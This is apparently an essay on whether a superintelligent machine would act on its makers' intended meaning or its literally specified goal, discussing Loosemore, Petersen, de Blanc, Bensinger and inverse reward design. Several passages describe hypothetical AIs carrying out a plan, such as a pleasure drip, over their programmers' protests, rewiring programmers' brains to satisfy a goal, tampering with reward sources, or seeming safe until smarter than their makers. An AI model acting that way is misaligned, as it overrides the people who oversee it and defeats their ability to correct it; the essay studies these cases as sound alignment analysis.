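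The Ethics Blog (2022) makes a more general criticism of Totschnig. He accuses his opponents of picturing future AI as a more powerful version of today's specialised programs, but the blog suggests that he may be picturing it as a human being who thinks self-critically about what to live for. Neither picture is strong evidence about machines that nobody has built yet.

Even if Totschnig is right, his conclusion counts against Kruel's view. He says we needn't fear a machine that turns the universe into paperclips, but also that we can't hope to control a superhuman machine by choosing its goal carefully. A machine that chose its own values might think the goal its makers intended was no better justified than the one they stated.

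Totschnig has another argument, which he considers more speculative but is harder to answer. An agent understands its goal through its understanding of the world, so learning more can change what the goal means to it. He borrows the philosopher Petersen's example of a machine that makes paperclips. If the machine has used up all the paper and all the people who might want to clip it, are the objects it makes still paperclips? Petersen thought engineers might avoid the question by specifying an alloy, a shape and a size. Totschnig replies that technical terms depend on scientific theories, as the definition of a metre depends on what physicists mean by light, a vacuum and a second. If the theories turned out to be wrong, the machine would have to reinterpret the specification or abandon it.

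If a machine replaces its instruments, or its goal refers to things in the outside world, its present goal may no longer determine what it should do. It then can't reject a new interpretation simply because it scores badly by the old one, since it is no longer clear what the old one requires. A program that adds up the readings of one particular instrument can avoid this problem, because it doesn't need a theory of what they measure.

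Totschnig compares the machine's position to the one we would be in if someone asked us to pursue a goal that mentioned phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed was released in burning. We could take the goal as that person understood it and conclude that nobody can achieve it. Or we could ask what that person would have wanted if they had known modern chemistry. Kruel's argument depends on the machine doing something like the second. Totschnig thinks the choice is difficult even for us, and compares it to the long dispute among lawyers over how to read an old constitution.

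## What a rational agent does when its goal is vague

A machine that scores the drip at 100 has a reason to reject any reading of its goal that scores the drip lower, but it has no such reason when its goal gives no score to some new kind of outcome. The machine still has to act, and Kruel could say that it would then go by what its makers meant, because it has no competing standard. This is a better argument than the one he made, since it doesn't require the machine to have a drive toward correctness that outweighs everything else in it.

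In his exchange with Bensinger, Kruel doubted that a machine with a vague goal could improve itself at all. He compared it to a perfect scientist with a hypothesis that makes no predictions, who would have nothing to test. He also imagined a car calculating the shortest route from Gotham City to Atlantis. A better route planner wouldn't help, because nobody has settled what would count as getting there. But a goal defined as an instrument reading would be exact enough to guide self-improvement, whatever the makers had meant by it.

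### Whether a goal can be vague at all

Bensinger answered that he didn't know what Kruel meant by a vague goal. On his account, a system's goals are the outcomes it tends to produce, and no outcome is vague or contradictory. If a machine makes paperclips on some days of the week and destroys them on others, he would say it has an odd preference, not that it is a sensible machine struggling with bad instructions. If Bensinger is right, premise 3 fails because a machine's goal has no vagueness for it to remove.

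Another commenter objected that volcanoes and protons also tend to produce outcomes. Bensinger accepted that one could describe them as having goals, but he thought such descriptions useful only for systems too complicated to explain mechanically. The commenter thought of a goal as an internal state that people could discover by experiment. Suppose a machine builds a shell around the Sun. Its goal may be that there is a shell around the Sun, or that there is a shell if there is a Sun. If the Sun disappeared, the machine would try to make a new Sun only if it had the first goal. The commenter also thought that a system could have the contradictory goal of making everything red and everything blue, which Bensinger did not count as a goal.

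The commenter's view fits a machine with explicit goal code, since a programmer could write the red-and-blue goal in one line, while Bensinger's fits a trained network, where nobody can locate the goal. But his definition removes vagueness only for an observer, who can wait to see what the machine does in a doubtful case. The machine has to decide what to do before then.

### Being unsure what one's own goal implies

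Another participant in the thread described an agent in that position. Its goal is explicit, but working out what the goal implies in a particular case takes a lot of computation, so the agent never fully knows its goal and has only beliefs about parts of it. In the extreme case, the goal is encrypted. The agent's behaviour doesn't reflect the goal at first, but the agent works on decrypting the goal and follows it once it is decrypted.

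A simpler case shows what such an agent would do. Suppose its code tells it to maximise measured pleasure if a certain digit of pi is even, and flourishing if that digit is odd. The digit is so far along that nobody has calculated it, so the agent gives each possibility an even chance. With the scores from the earlier example, where the drip gets 100 for pleasure and 0 for flourishing and the flourishing society gets 60 and 100, its options are worth:

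Drip: (0.5 × 100) + (0.5 × 0) = 50

Flourishing society: (0.5 × 60) + (0.5 × 100) = 80

Calculate the digit, then choose: (0.5 × 100) + (0.5 × 100) = 100

If the agent would lose fewer than 20 points by doing the calculation, it will do it first. This agent does much of what premise 3 describes. It examines its own goal and wants the correct answer, because it would lose many points with a wrong one. But the correct answer depends on a digit of pi, and the agent would learn nothing about that digit if its makers protested that they had always meant flourishing.

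An agent's makers could sometimes help it learn what its goal is. If the goal were encrypted and they had kept the key, the agent would have good reason to ask them for it. But it would only be trying to learn what they had written, so if their memory differed from the decrypted file, it would believe the file.

Bensinger doubted that a well-encrypted goal is a goal. By that standard, almost any object could count as a goal for a machine that could read it, even a copy of *The Wind in the Willows* installed where other machines have their goals. He is probably right about goals that no machine will ever decode. The agent in the pi example is different, because the two possibilities already guide what it does.

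The pi example is also easier than Kruel's problem, because the agent only has to find an answer that the goal already determines, while a truly vague goal may not determine any answer.

### Carrying a goal over to a better model of the world

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the clearest formal example of such a gap. An agent's *ontology* is its model of what the world contains and how it behaves. When the agent replaces that model with a better one, a utility function written in the old terms may no longer apply, which de Blanc calls an *ontological crisis*. In his example, an agent that learned classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of how atoms move. If it then adopts quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms, and it can't plan until it has worked out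 what its goal now requires.

Programmers could avoid the problem by defining the goal, as in AIXI, in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people want an agent to change the world, not its own inputs, and an agent might tamper with any outside system that supplied its rewards. Programmers could also forbid the agent to change its model, but an agent with a fixed model wouldn't be very powerful. So a self-improving machine with a goal about the outside world will probably face the problem eventually, and to that extent premise 3 is right.

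De Blanc suggests a way to translate the goal automatically. In the models he considers, the world is in one of a limited number of hidden states. The agent acts, the state changes with certain probabilities, and the agent observes something that depends on the new state. To score a state in the new model, the agent finds that state's counterparts in the old model, multiplies each counterpart's old score by a probability, and adds the results.

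He tests the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor four squares long. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so that square scores 1 and the others score 0. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program matched the squares like this:

| New square | Counterpart in the old model | Score |
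|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) | 1 |

The agent goes to the new right end, as most people would expect. The program found this match by looking for the translation that lets each model imitate the other as closely as possible. For example, the new model predicts that an agent on square 3 that moves right will reach square 4. To check the translation, the program converts square 3 into old square 2 or 3. Moving right from there leads to old square 3 or 4. Converting that result back gives new square 4 a probability of only about 36 per cent and new square 5 about 50 per cent.

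De Blanc measures such errors by *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match. Here the divergence is the natural logarithm of 1/0.36, or about 1, because the new model is certain of square 4. The program adds up these errors for every square and both actions, in both directions, along with similar errors about what the agent would see. It then adjusts the translation to minimize the total. Starting from random points, it settled on several different translations, and de Blanc reports the best of ten runs. A machine that stopped at one of the other translations might have ended up with a different goal.

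This calculation doesn't take into account what the programmers intended. Suppose they wanted the agent at the right end because they believed its charging socket was there, three steps from the left end. The socket is at the right end in the four-square model, but in the real corridor it is by square 4 and the right end is square 5. The method still sends the agent to square 5, and de Blanc thinks that stopping one square short would stretch plausibility. He also requires that the names of the states make no difference, so the programmers couldn't have prevented the mistake by naming the model's right-end square "socket".

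A defender of Kruel could point out that de Blanc judges the result by human intuition and suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes. De Blanc also calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method assumes that the agent's sensors stay the same, so it doesn't cover a machine that replaces its cameras with molecular instruments, which is the case that best supports Kruel. De Blanc therefore hasn't shown that fit between models is the right standard. But his agent does resolve an unclear goal without considering what anyone meant, which shows that an agent needn't consult its makers to get past such a crisis.

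LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis* suggests that if no good method is available, a machine might lose all ability to understand the world and so pose no threat. It might also reassess its preferences in ways that make it dangerous, perhaps without anyone noticing until something went wrong.

The difficulty may look different if goals aren't utility functions. In *On goal-models*, the AI researcher Ngo describes a goal as a model of how an agent wants the world to be, much like its model of how the world is. Such a goal could presumably be as sketchy as any other model, and the agent would need some way to fill in the details. Ngo calls the idea inchoate, and it doesn't obviously help Kruel. What the makers meant would be part of the agent's model of how the world is, and the agent would still need a reason to adopt it as part of its goal.

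### Learning what one wants

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, tries to supply such a reason. He points out that even "maximise paperclips" leaves a lot open. A machine with that goal would have to decide whether staples count, and whether a clip still counts if it is 20 nanometres long or would snap when used. Showing it a sample doesn't settle this, because someone still has to specify how other objects must resemble the sample. The machine can't have all the answers from the start, so Petersen concludes that it must learn its final goal.

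But learning a final goal seems impossible. If a machine used some deeper standard to correct its goal, that standard would apparently be its real final goal, as with Totschnig's machine. If it had no such standard, the change would be arbitrary and the machine wouldn't have learned anything. Petersen calls this *Hume's dilemma*.

His solution is *specificationism*, the view that some practical reasoning consists in making vague ends more definite. He cites Aurel Kolnai's *Deliberation Is of Ends* (1962) and a 1975 essay by David Wiggins as key works. A retired nurse, for example, may want to do something useful with her time without having anything more exact in mind. She considers teaching first aid and visiting hospice patients, and chooses the visits. In choosing them she partly decides what being useful will mean for her, so it would be artificial to say that she had wanted to do this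 all along, or that visiting is just a means to usefulness.

According to Petersen, overall coherence guides such reasoning, and this standard can rule out some choices but is too formal to count as a goal itself. For example, a goal is incoherent if it both requires and forbids clips under 20 nanometres, and a machine can't coherently aim to make clips from a material it believes doesn't exist.

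This describes the nurse well, who has friends, habits and other commitments that a new plan must fit. A machine that cares only about paperclips has far fewer commitments for a plan to fit. It could coherently decide to count every clip-shaped object as a paperclip, useful or not. Petersen accepts that coherence alone may not lead to ethics, and mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. He therefore adds an argument about what a machine would believe about itself.

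### From a machine's successors to its makers

Petersen begins with Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. The philosopher Sharon Street imagines a similar woman, Hortense, who books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic. Hortense knows that she will be horrified on the day and cancel, so she has to plot against her future self, perhaps hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen thinks this shows that she is incoherent, and that a coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves. Bensinger says that the machine that makes and destroys paperclips on different days has one strange preference, and he would presumably say the same of Hortense. But Hortense fights herself over the same operation, which makes Petersen's description more natural.

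A machine's future selves are harder to identify than Hortense's. Software can copy itself or change its personality, so there may be no clear difference between a machine's later self and a separate machine that inherits its goals. Bostrom suggests grouping such systems by the goals they share, in what he calls *teleological threads*. Petersen extends this idea backwards: if a machine's successors belong to its thread, so do its predecessors, including its human designers. The machine would therefore have to consider why the designers wanted paperclips to find out what its goal is. It would conclude that they wanted useful ones, and would leave some paper and some people to use them.

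This is the closest any philosopher discussed here comes to Kruel's premise 4, and it gives the makers' intention a role that doesn't depend on the machine already wanting to obey. But the backward step, to the designers, is the weakest. A machine has a practical reason to care what its successors want, because they will act after it and may undo its work, but it can't affect what its designers have already done, so it has no such reason to care what they wanted.

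Petersen can reply that he is talking about what the machine is, and that no sharp line separates it from its designers. But the machine and its designers can still have different goals. The machine's nearest predecessor is an earlier version of its own code, which had the stated goal. If threads to its predecessors help settle what the machine wants, that version should count for at least as much as the designers.

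Even if the step works, it would lead the machine to consider more than its makers' goals. Petersen imagines a mad scientist who designs the machine to turn everything and everyone into paperclips, as revenge on her first boss, who ran an office supply store. The machine would see that she also belongs to older threads of purpose, with no sharp line between her goals and other people's. It would then try to reconcile everyone's goals, which Petersen thinks is plausibly what ethical reasoning is. His machine would therefore disobey her, whereas Kruel's would do what she meant.

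Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent. His argument relies on five claims that he thinks Bostrom accepts and one of his own, about predecessors. For all six to have a 30 per cent chance of being true together, each would need a probability of about 82 per cent on average, given the ones before it. That seems high for the claim about predecessors. He also admits that his argument may not apply to a goal simple enough to specify completely, and that a superintelligence with such a goal would leave us "in serious trouble".

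### Which rule fills the gap

De Blanc briefly suggests that a vague goal could also be described as a utility function that scores some states of the world and leaves the agent to generalise to the rest. Suppose a machine's makers have scored thousands of ordinary scenes, such as picnics and hospital wards, in which measured pleasure and flourishing always go together. Either quantity would then reproduce the scores exactly. But the makers never scored the drip, which produces measured pleasure without flourishing.

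The machine could give each reading a weight. If pleasure gets a weight of *w* and flourishing gets the rest, the plans are worth:

Drip: 100*w*

Flourishing society: 60*w* + 100(1 − *w*) = 100 − 40*w*

The drip is worth more if *w* is above five sevenths, or about 71 per cent. A machine that set the weights by what its makers probably meant would give pleasure a weight of 1 per cent and build the flourishing society. But it could also prefer simpler readings. A common rule in learning theory halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra binary digit needed to state it. If measured pleasure took two digits fewer to describe than flourishing, it would get four times the weight, or 80 per cent. The drip would then be worth 80 and the flourishing society 68.

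Both machines understand the scores they were given and extend them consistently. The second may know that its makers would be appalled. Kruel could show that it is irrational only with a principle of rationality that requires agents to fill gaps in their goals with their makers' intentions. Petersen discusses a design of this weighted kind, in which a *value criterion* determines how likely each utility function is to be the right one. He says it is a mystery how people could specify that criterion in detail. If the criterion referred to what the makers meant, the machine would follow their intention, but only because they had chosen that criterion.

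Kruel's defenders could still say that the makers' intention is the natural choice. The scores exist only because the makers wanted something, and what they wanted explains the pattern better than a coincidence would. That is a good reason to look to the makers' intention when trying to find out what the scores were for. But the nurse can decide what "useful" will mean for her without asking what the person who taught her the word had in mind. A machine extending its goal is in a similar position unless it already treats the scores as evidence of somebody's wishes.

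The repair also helps only where the goal leaves something open. A machine could follow its makers' intention in every doubtful case and still act on a mistake that its code states unambiguously. Suppose the code scores the drip at 100 for anyone who is conscious and gives no score for people in comas. The machine might consult its makers about the coma patients and put everyone else on the drip.

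## Whether a machine that knows it can err must doubt its goal

If a machine's code plainly scores the drip at 100, the machine doesn't need its makers' intention to work out what its goal is. Loosemore thinks it would stop anyway. It would know that its reasoning sometimes goes wrong, its programmers would be telling it that this was such an occasion, and he finds it incredible that a superintelligence could know all this and carry on. His argument requires only that the machine have accurate beliefs about its limitations, which a superintelligence surely would. The machine doesn't need a drive to be correct or a vague goal.

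He gave the paper at a symposium of AI researchers in 2014. In 2015 he posted a longer version online and argued about it at length with readers, several of whom accused him of attacking a view nobody held.

### A logical machine and a swarm

Loosemore first describes the kind of machine he thinks the doom stories assume, which he calls *Canonical Logical AI*. It stores knowledge in small units that each stand for something definite in the world. Logical rules combine the units into statements, attach a degree of truth to each, and derive new statements from old ones. A separate component holds the goal as another statement and chooses plans by expected utility. An engineer could find the statement that sets the machine's goal, such as maximising pleasure.

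Loosemore's alternative, *Swarm Relaxation Intelligence*, has no such line. Its units may mean nothing individually, and their combined effect depends on activity inside them. The units are linked by *weak constraints*. Each constraint pushes some units towards agreement but gives way if enough others push harder. The network keeps adjusting until it settles into a state that satisfies the constraints reasonably well overall. People seem to recognise a half-hidden object in much the same way, by combining many small clues into one interpretation. Loosemore expects the machine's motives to work like the rest of its thinking.

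Human beings are his working examples of this design, and he points out that nobody has built a logical machine with anything like their abilities. This is a fair objection to calling the behaviour of logical machines inevitable. It still holds, since the most capable systems are now trained neural networks, which resemble his swarm more than his logical machine, though not quite either.

### The Doctrine of Logical Infallibility

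The simplest logic program starts from axioms and adds whatever follows from them. Engineers make such programs more flexible by letting them retract statements and use probabilities. According to Loosemore, people who speculate about future AI still assume that, like the simplest program, the machine never checks whether the reasoning behind its conclusions was sound. It may be only 95 per cent sure that a plan will work, but it can't consider that it might have reached that figure by faulty reasoning. He calls this assumption the *Doctrine of Logical Infallibility*.

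He lists five facts that any intelligent machine would know about itself:

- Many of its abstract concepts have no clear boundaries in the world.
- New information can overturn what it now believes.
- The probabilities it uses are open to many kinds of unavoidable error.
- Its reasoning methods may be under constant revision, which can have unexpected effects, especially on long or abstract arguments.
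- It has to cut its searches short for lack of resources, and its conclusions can depend on exactly where it stopped.

All five seem true of any machine that people could build. Loosemore concludes that a machine that knew them, but had to treat its conclusions as final, would have a contradiction at its core. He expects it to notice this and look for a compromise. The best compromise would be to rewrite itself to take in as much context as possible, which would turn it into a swarm. It would also put the code that checks its plans against its programmers' intentions in the most secure place it could. Even the worst-designed logical machine would therefore make itself safe. In the longer version he adds that it would do this to avoid becoming unstable, not out of regard for human values.

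A machine can know that it is fallible and still act on its conclusions without contradicting itself. Doctors do this whenever they treat a patient on a diagnosis that might be wrong. If the pleasure maximiser thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that it is wrong about the drip, and that the drip would produce no pleasure in that case, the drip's expected value is still 0.95 × 100 = 95, against 60 for the flourishing society. One of Loosemore's readers made the same point, that knowing you are fallible doesn't change which course of action you think is best.

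A machine that knows it can err would have a reason to try the drip on a few people first and to avoid steps it couldn't reverse. This caution might give its makers time to intervene. But the machine would be testing only whether the drip raises measured pleasure, and a successful trial would make it more confident.

### What the Golem Genie is certain of

Loosemore offers two main pieces of evidence that other people hold the doctrine. One is an imagined conversation in which the programmers tell the machine that its drip plan is a mistake. He says the doom stories make sense only if the machine replies, "I don't care." The other is a passage from Muehlhauser and Helm's *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012).

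Muehlhauser and Helm ask readers to imagine an unstoppably powerful genie that will enforce whatever set of moral principles it is given throughout the universe until the end of time. They call it a *Golem Genie*, after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly as its owner says, for example by polishing a dish until it is as thin as paper. If told to maximise pleasure, the genie will fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasurable experience there is. They expect bad results from any existing moral theory because the genie is both enormously powerful and literal, by which they mean that it "recognizes only precise specifications of rules and values". Loosemore reads this description as a clear statement of his doctrine.

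Muehlhauser and Helm's text doesn't support that reading. A specification of values determines what the genie aims at, and they don't claim that the genie is certain of its reasoning or would refuse to correct a calculation. If it discovered that its tiny minds felt nothing, it could admit the mistake and design better ones. They do say that the genie lacks common sense, but they define common sense as a set of human psychological adaptations, which an artificial mind need not share. Loosemore also accuses them of sleight of hand, as if they had blamed the apparent inconsistency on the puny expectations of unintelligent humans. But they warn that the genie would produce a universe nobody wants, without suggesting that people would object only because they were too stupid to appreciate it.

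His case is stronger on the design that Muehlhauser and Helm assume. In a footnote, they say they have in mind a goal system built around a utility function, which assigns value to states of the world. They also say that a machine's power to achieve its goals is no reason to expect it ever to decide it has made enough paperclips and change its goal. This claim that goals stay rigid can be disputed, but it doesn't imply that the machine thinks its reasoning is infallible.

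In the online discussion, Loosemore added that Omohundro had agreed with him in conversation that the doctrine was implicit in the machines Omohundro had described. This is second-hand, and it is unclear what Omohundro took the doctrine to mean.

### Mistaken by what standard?

One of Loosemore's readers suggested that he was really objecting to infallibility about goals. A machine might be humble about all its beliefs and still have no way to conclude that its goal was mistaken. An error is a failure to meet some standard, and the machine judges its plans by its goal. To judge the goal itself mistaken, it would need another standard, and that standard would then seem to be its real goal, as with Totschnig's machine.

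Loosemore's own example shows why the standard matters. He imagined a gardening machine that has to pick strawberries and concludes with certainty that it should use a flamethrower, even though it knows the fruit will reach the kitchen as charcoal and can hear the people there protesting. If its goal is to deliver edible fruit, the plan is a mistake, and a sensible machine would drop it. But if its goal is only to get the strawberries off the plants and into the kitchen as quickly as possible, and charred ones count, the plan may succeed. The machine knows the same things about strawberries and kitchens in both cases. Loosemore admitted that he had made the example up quickly, but he thought the details didn't matter.

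Another reader compared a faulty goal to faulty arithmetic. If a programmer forces a machine to use a calculating routine that contains a bug, the machine will check its sums with the same routine and get the same wrong answers. The reader thought the machine would never notice. This is probably too strong, because a machine that believed seven and five made eleven would eventually find itself with an object left over. A faulty goal is harder to detect than a faulty sum because a goal makes no predictions, so nothing the pleasure maximiser observes will show that it should have been maximising something else.

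A fallible machine ought to have one kind of doubt about its goal. Its memory might be damaged, or an earlier rewrite might have gone wrong, so it could reasonably wonder whether its present goal is the one it started with. But it would check its goal against the original code, so finding the line about measured pleasure intact in an old backup would settle the doubt.

The prediction that the machine would repair itself has the same problem. A pleasure maximiser would welcome more flexible reasoning if it increased measured pleasure, but it would judge changes by its present goal and so would not spread its motivation over many other concerns. In some designs it might be unable to improve its reasoning without disturbing its goal, and would then have to give up some of one to protect the other. One reader pointed out that a machine that refused to change for this reason would be less powerful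 and so less of a threat, which is reassuring, but for a different reason from the one Loosemore gives.

### The programmers protest twice

In Loosemore's imagined conversation, the programmers tell the machine that its reasoning can reach conclusions that conflict with the evidence. They call a design error that makes the machine act against their intentions "a perfect example of such an error". Whether this objection should persuade the machine depends on what the programmers are claiming.

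In one version of the conversation, they tell the pleasure maximiser that it has its neuroscience wrong. It has assumed that there is only a 10 per cent chance that the brain adapts to the drip, in which case the drip would yield 50 instead of 100. So far the drip is worth:

(0.9 × 100) + (0.1 × 50) = 95

The programmers say they have run a trial in which the pleasure readings fell by half. The machine asks for the data and checks the instruments. It judges that such results are 81 times as likely if the brain adapts as if it doesn't. The odds of adaptation move from 1 to 9 against to 9 to 1 in favour, or 90 per cent, and the drip is now worth:

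(0.1 × 100) + (0.9 × 50) = 55

This is less than the 60 it expects from the flourishing society, so it tells the programmers they were right and cancels the drip. A machine that followed the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility would have refused to look at the trial.

In the other version, the programmers tell the machine that they never cared about instrument readings as such, that they carelessly chose them as a stand-in for happiness, and that the drip horrifies them. The machine asks whether they expect the readings to be lower than it has calculated, and they admit that they don't. It replies that it believes them, and agrees that they made a design error and that its plan conflicts with their intentions. It then goes ahead because the scores are still 100 and 60.

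The machine has listened to the programmers as carefully as before, and its beliefs about them are accurate. The problem is the phrase "a perfect example". The design error is the programmers' mistake, judged by what they wanted, not a conclusion the machine drew that conflicts with the evidence. The machine can therefore accept everything it has learned about its own fallibility and still reject the comparison.

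Loosemore later listed the evidence he thought the machine would have to ignore. People would scream, beg it to stop, and patiently explain that happiness can't be separated from the whole range of human desires. The screams show that people are unhappy now, but the machine expects the drip to cure that within minutes. The explanation is a better objection. If the machine's goal is human happiness, whatever happiness turns out to be, then people's account of it is evidence about a fact the goal depends on, and a superintelligence should take it very seriously. Loosemore may well be right about a machine of that kind.

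A reader drew a similar contrast between two AI nannies. The first must make people's brain chemistry match a recorded sample, so what truly makes them happy is irrelevant to its task. The second must do whatever its programmers say will make people happy, so it could learn that it had misunderstood them. But even the second nanny could not learn from its programmers' fallibility that it should serve all of humanity instead, unless they told it to.

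### What Loosemore said in reply

Loosemore answered that the doctrine was only his label for behaviour his opponents openly predict. They say the machine will understand that its plan conflicts with everything it knows about the words in its goal, and will carry out the plan anyway. A machine that does this, for whatever reason, is treating its planning system as infallible.

This changes the doctrine. A reader pointed out that doing something foolish because you are sure you are right differs from seeing that it is foolish and being unable to stop. Loosemore said he saw no substantial difference, but his argument depends on there being one. The claim that the machine can't doubt its reasoning conflicts with the five facts, but Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser don't seem to hold it. They do hold that the machine will pursue a goal its makers regret giving it, which is consistent with all five.

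He also asked why the inconsistency would appear only when the goal was happiness. A machine that made such plans, he argued, might just as well try to cook eggs with a table saw. This repeats his older argument about stupid machines and overlooks the difference between the two plans. The saw leaves the eggs uncooked, so the machine fails by its own standard and can learn from the failure. The drip gives it no such failure, because it produces all the pleasure the machine was aiming for.

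Yudkowsky, in a passage that Loosemore quotes, expects the machine to appear to work well during development and turn dangerous only once it is smarter than its programmers. This counts against the hope, which Loosemore might still hold, that they would notice a bad goal while the machine was weak. For example, a pleasure maximiser that couldn't yet build a drip might well arrange concerts instead. How much warning the programmers got would depend on how closely the stated goal matched the intended one in the situations they tested.

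His best reply was that the doom stories unfairly leave out obvious precautions that competent engineers would take, even though the stories are supposed to show that a machine could go wrong after its makers had done their best. Practising engineers build in sanity checks, and they could have a machine shut itself down and ask for help when its plan conflicted badly with what people were telling it. This is reasonable, but the machine would then be safe because of that precaution, not because it knew it was fallible.

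### One explicit goal and many weak constraints

Some readers thought that the two sides were assuming different machines without saying so. Loosemore's critics assumed that the goal was stored separately from the machine's knowledge, so nothing it learned about happiness could change the goal. Loosemore assumed a system without that separation, and asked what could stop its knowledge of happiness from affecting its motives. Each side's conclusions were sensible for the machine it had in mind. One critic said that a fixed goal was no more controversial than the fact that programs execute their code. Another reader replied that a program also executes its code when it crashes, and nobody says that crashing was its goal. So a machine may always execute its code and still have unstable goals.

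When readers pressed him on what a machine without a rigid goal would want, Loosemore suggested giving up the special status of final goals and relying on a very large number of constraints. To see why this could help, suppose a machine has twenty equally weighted constraints. One favours measured pleasure, and the other nineteen favour things like consent, friendship and the freedom to change one's mind. The drip fully satisfies the pleasure constraint and none of the others, so it scores 1. The flourishing society scores 0.6 for pleasure and 1 for each of the rest, for a total of 19.6.

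Suppose some of the nineteen constraints are faulty and favour the drip instead. The society still wins by 10.6 to 10 if nine are faulty, but loses by 11 to 9.6 if ten are. If each constraint independently has a 10 per cent chance of being faulty, the chance of ten or more faults is about four in a million. A single explicit goal with the same chance of error would fail one time in ten.

Loosemore relied on this independence when he told a critic that thousands of constraints would all have to fail separately for the machine to go badly wrong. But constraints learned from the same people, or by the same training method, can share a fault. A 1 per cent chance that one mistake corrupts all nineteen raises the risk to about 1 per cent, roughly 2,500 times the earlier figure.

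The critic also objected that people disagree about what matters, so constraints drawn from all of them might not settle on anything good. Loosemore compared the process to vision, in which a thousand clues usually agree on what a scene contains. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because what is actually in the scene normally explains why the clues agree. His human examples aren't fully reassuring either. Most people are safe to be around, but some will kill over an inconvenience, and no person has had the power of a superintelligence.

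A swarm might therefore be much less likely than a logical machine to fail because of one bad line, but harder to inspect. The programmers of a logical machine can at least read its goal before they switch it on. If most of a swarm's constraints shared a fault, its programmers might have to discover it from what the swarm did.

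## Making the intended meaning part of the goal

In the drip example, one machine built the flourishing society because its goal referred to what its programmers meant. That goal did not come from the machine's rationality, but engineers might give a machine such a goal. Programmers have wanted something like this for a long time. On the Symbolics Lisp Machine, an early computer for AI research, a user whose command produced an error could type DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean", and the machine would try to guess the intended command. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* reports that this worked surprisingly often. A wrong guess did little harm, since the user could try again.

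Yudkowsky considered a DWIM ("Do What I Mean") instruction for superintelligent machines in 2011, in a passage that Loosemore quotes. He thought it an extremely good idea for a machine to check its code against its programmers' intentions. But the programmers would have to write the checking instruction in code too, and they could get that code wrong. If they told the machine to maximise their satisfaction with its code, it might satisfy them more by rewiring their brains with nanotechnology than by making any possible improvement to the code.

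Loosemore finds this odd. If the machine has to ask the programmers before it acts, he asks, why did it rewire their brains first? His objection holds for a machine with a firm rule to ask first, but the machine in Yudkowsky's example has no such rule. It is instructed to increase a quantity, and rewiring the programmers increases it. Programmers could write either instruction while thinking of it as "do what I mean". Even with the rule to ask first, they would have to define which actions need approval and how much persuasion the machine may use before their answer stops counting.

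### Three routes to a helpful machine

In a 2013 essay, Bensinger distinguishes three ways to build a machine that satisfies our preferences. Programmers could solve the problem of meaning in general, build a machine that follows the real meaning of its instructions, and then tell it to satisfy our preferences. They could work out what preferences are in general and program the machine to discover ours and satisfy them. Or they could work out what humans prefer and write that into the machine.

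People who expect safety to be easy usually have the first route in mind, and Bensinger has several doubts about it. An early seed AI may be too simple to grasp even an instruction to start understanding people. The problem of meaning may turn out to be ten thousand separate problems. Interpreting people correctly may also require a good account of their beliefs and values, in which case programmers who took the first route would also have to do the work of the second.

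Most of these doubts look weaker now that developers have trained language models to interpret everyday requests well without first solving the problem of meaning. But Bensinger also points out that a machine that understands an instruction can still have a dangerous amount of freedom in how it carries it out. Suppose a farmer asks a machine to get rid of the mice in her barn by the weekend. The machine may know exactly which mice and which barn she means, but she hasn't said how much money it may spend, or whether it may use a poison that could reach the well. It could answer those questions if it had her preferences to go by. That is why Bensinger thinks the second and third routes would clearly produce a safe machine if they worked, though he doesn't claim that either is easy. He isn't sure that the first route would produce a safe machine even if it worked.

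### The stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) takes something like the second route for one kind of instruction, a reward function that an engineer has written. It proposes that a robot treat the stated reward as evidence of what the engineer wants, rather than as the definition of its goal.

In one example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot called Rob to drive to a target. She expects it to encounter grass and dirt paths, so she writes a reward for reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass where possible. When Rob reaches terrain she didn't think of, she has to rely on it to work out what she wanted.

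The method assumes that a designer is likely to write a given reward to the extent that it leads to behaviour she really wants in the environment she has in mind, which the paper calls the training environment. Rob can then reason backwards, using this formula, in which ∝ means "is proportional to":

P(true reward | stated reward) ∝ P(true reward) × P(stated reward | true reward, training environment)

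The first term on the right is the *prior*, the probability Rob gave to that true reward before seeing what Alice wrote. The second is the probability that a designer who wanted that true reward would have written the stated one for the training environment. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors make this second probability proportional to exp(β × *V*), where *V* measures how good the resulting behaviour is by the true reward and β measures how good a designer Rob takes Alice to be.

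Suppose Alice could have written only two rewards, one that penalises grass and one that ignores it. On her test lawn, the first sends Rob round by a dirt path and the second sends it straight across. With β at 1 and some invented values, the chances come out like this:

| What Alice truly wants | Value of the dirt path | Value of crossing the grass | Chance that she penalises grass |
|---|---|---|---|
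| To spare the grass | 8 | 5 | 95% |
| Speed only | 8 | 10 | 12% |

Alice did write the penalty, so if Rob started out thinking the two wishes were equally likely, it now puts the probability that she wants to spare the grass at 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.12), or about 89 per cent. If β were 0, the probability would have stayed at 50 per cent, because Rob would assume that Alice writes rewards at random.

This is a numerical version of charitable interpretation, and the paper compares it to how people understand one another. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red will usually infer that not all are, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. Rob makes the same kind of inference from the rewards Alice could have written but didn't.

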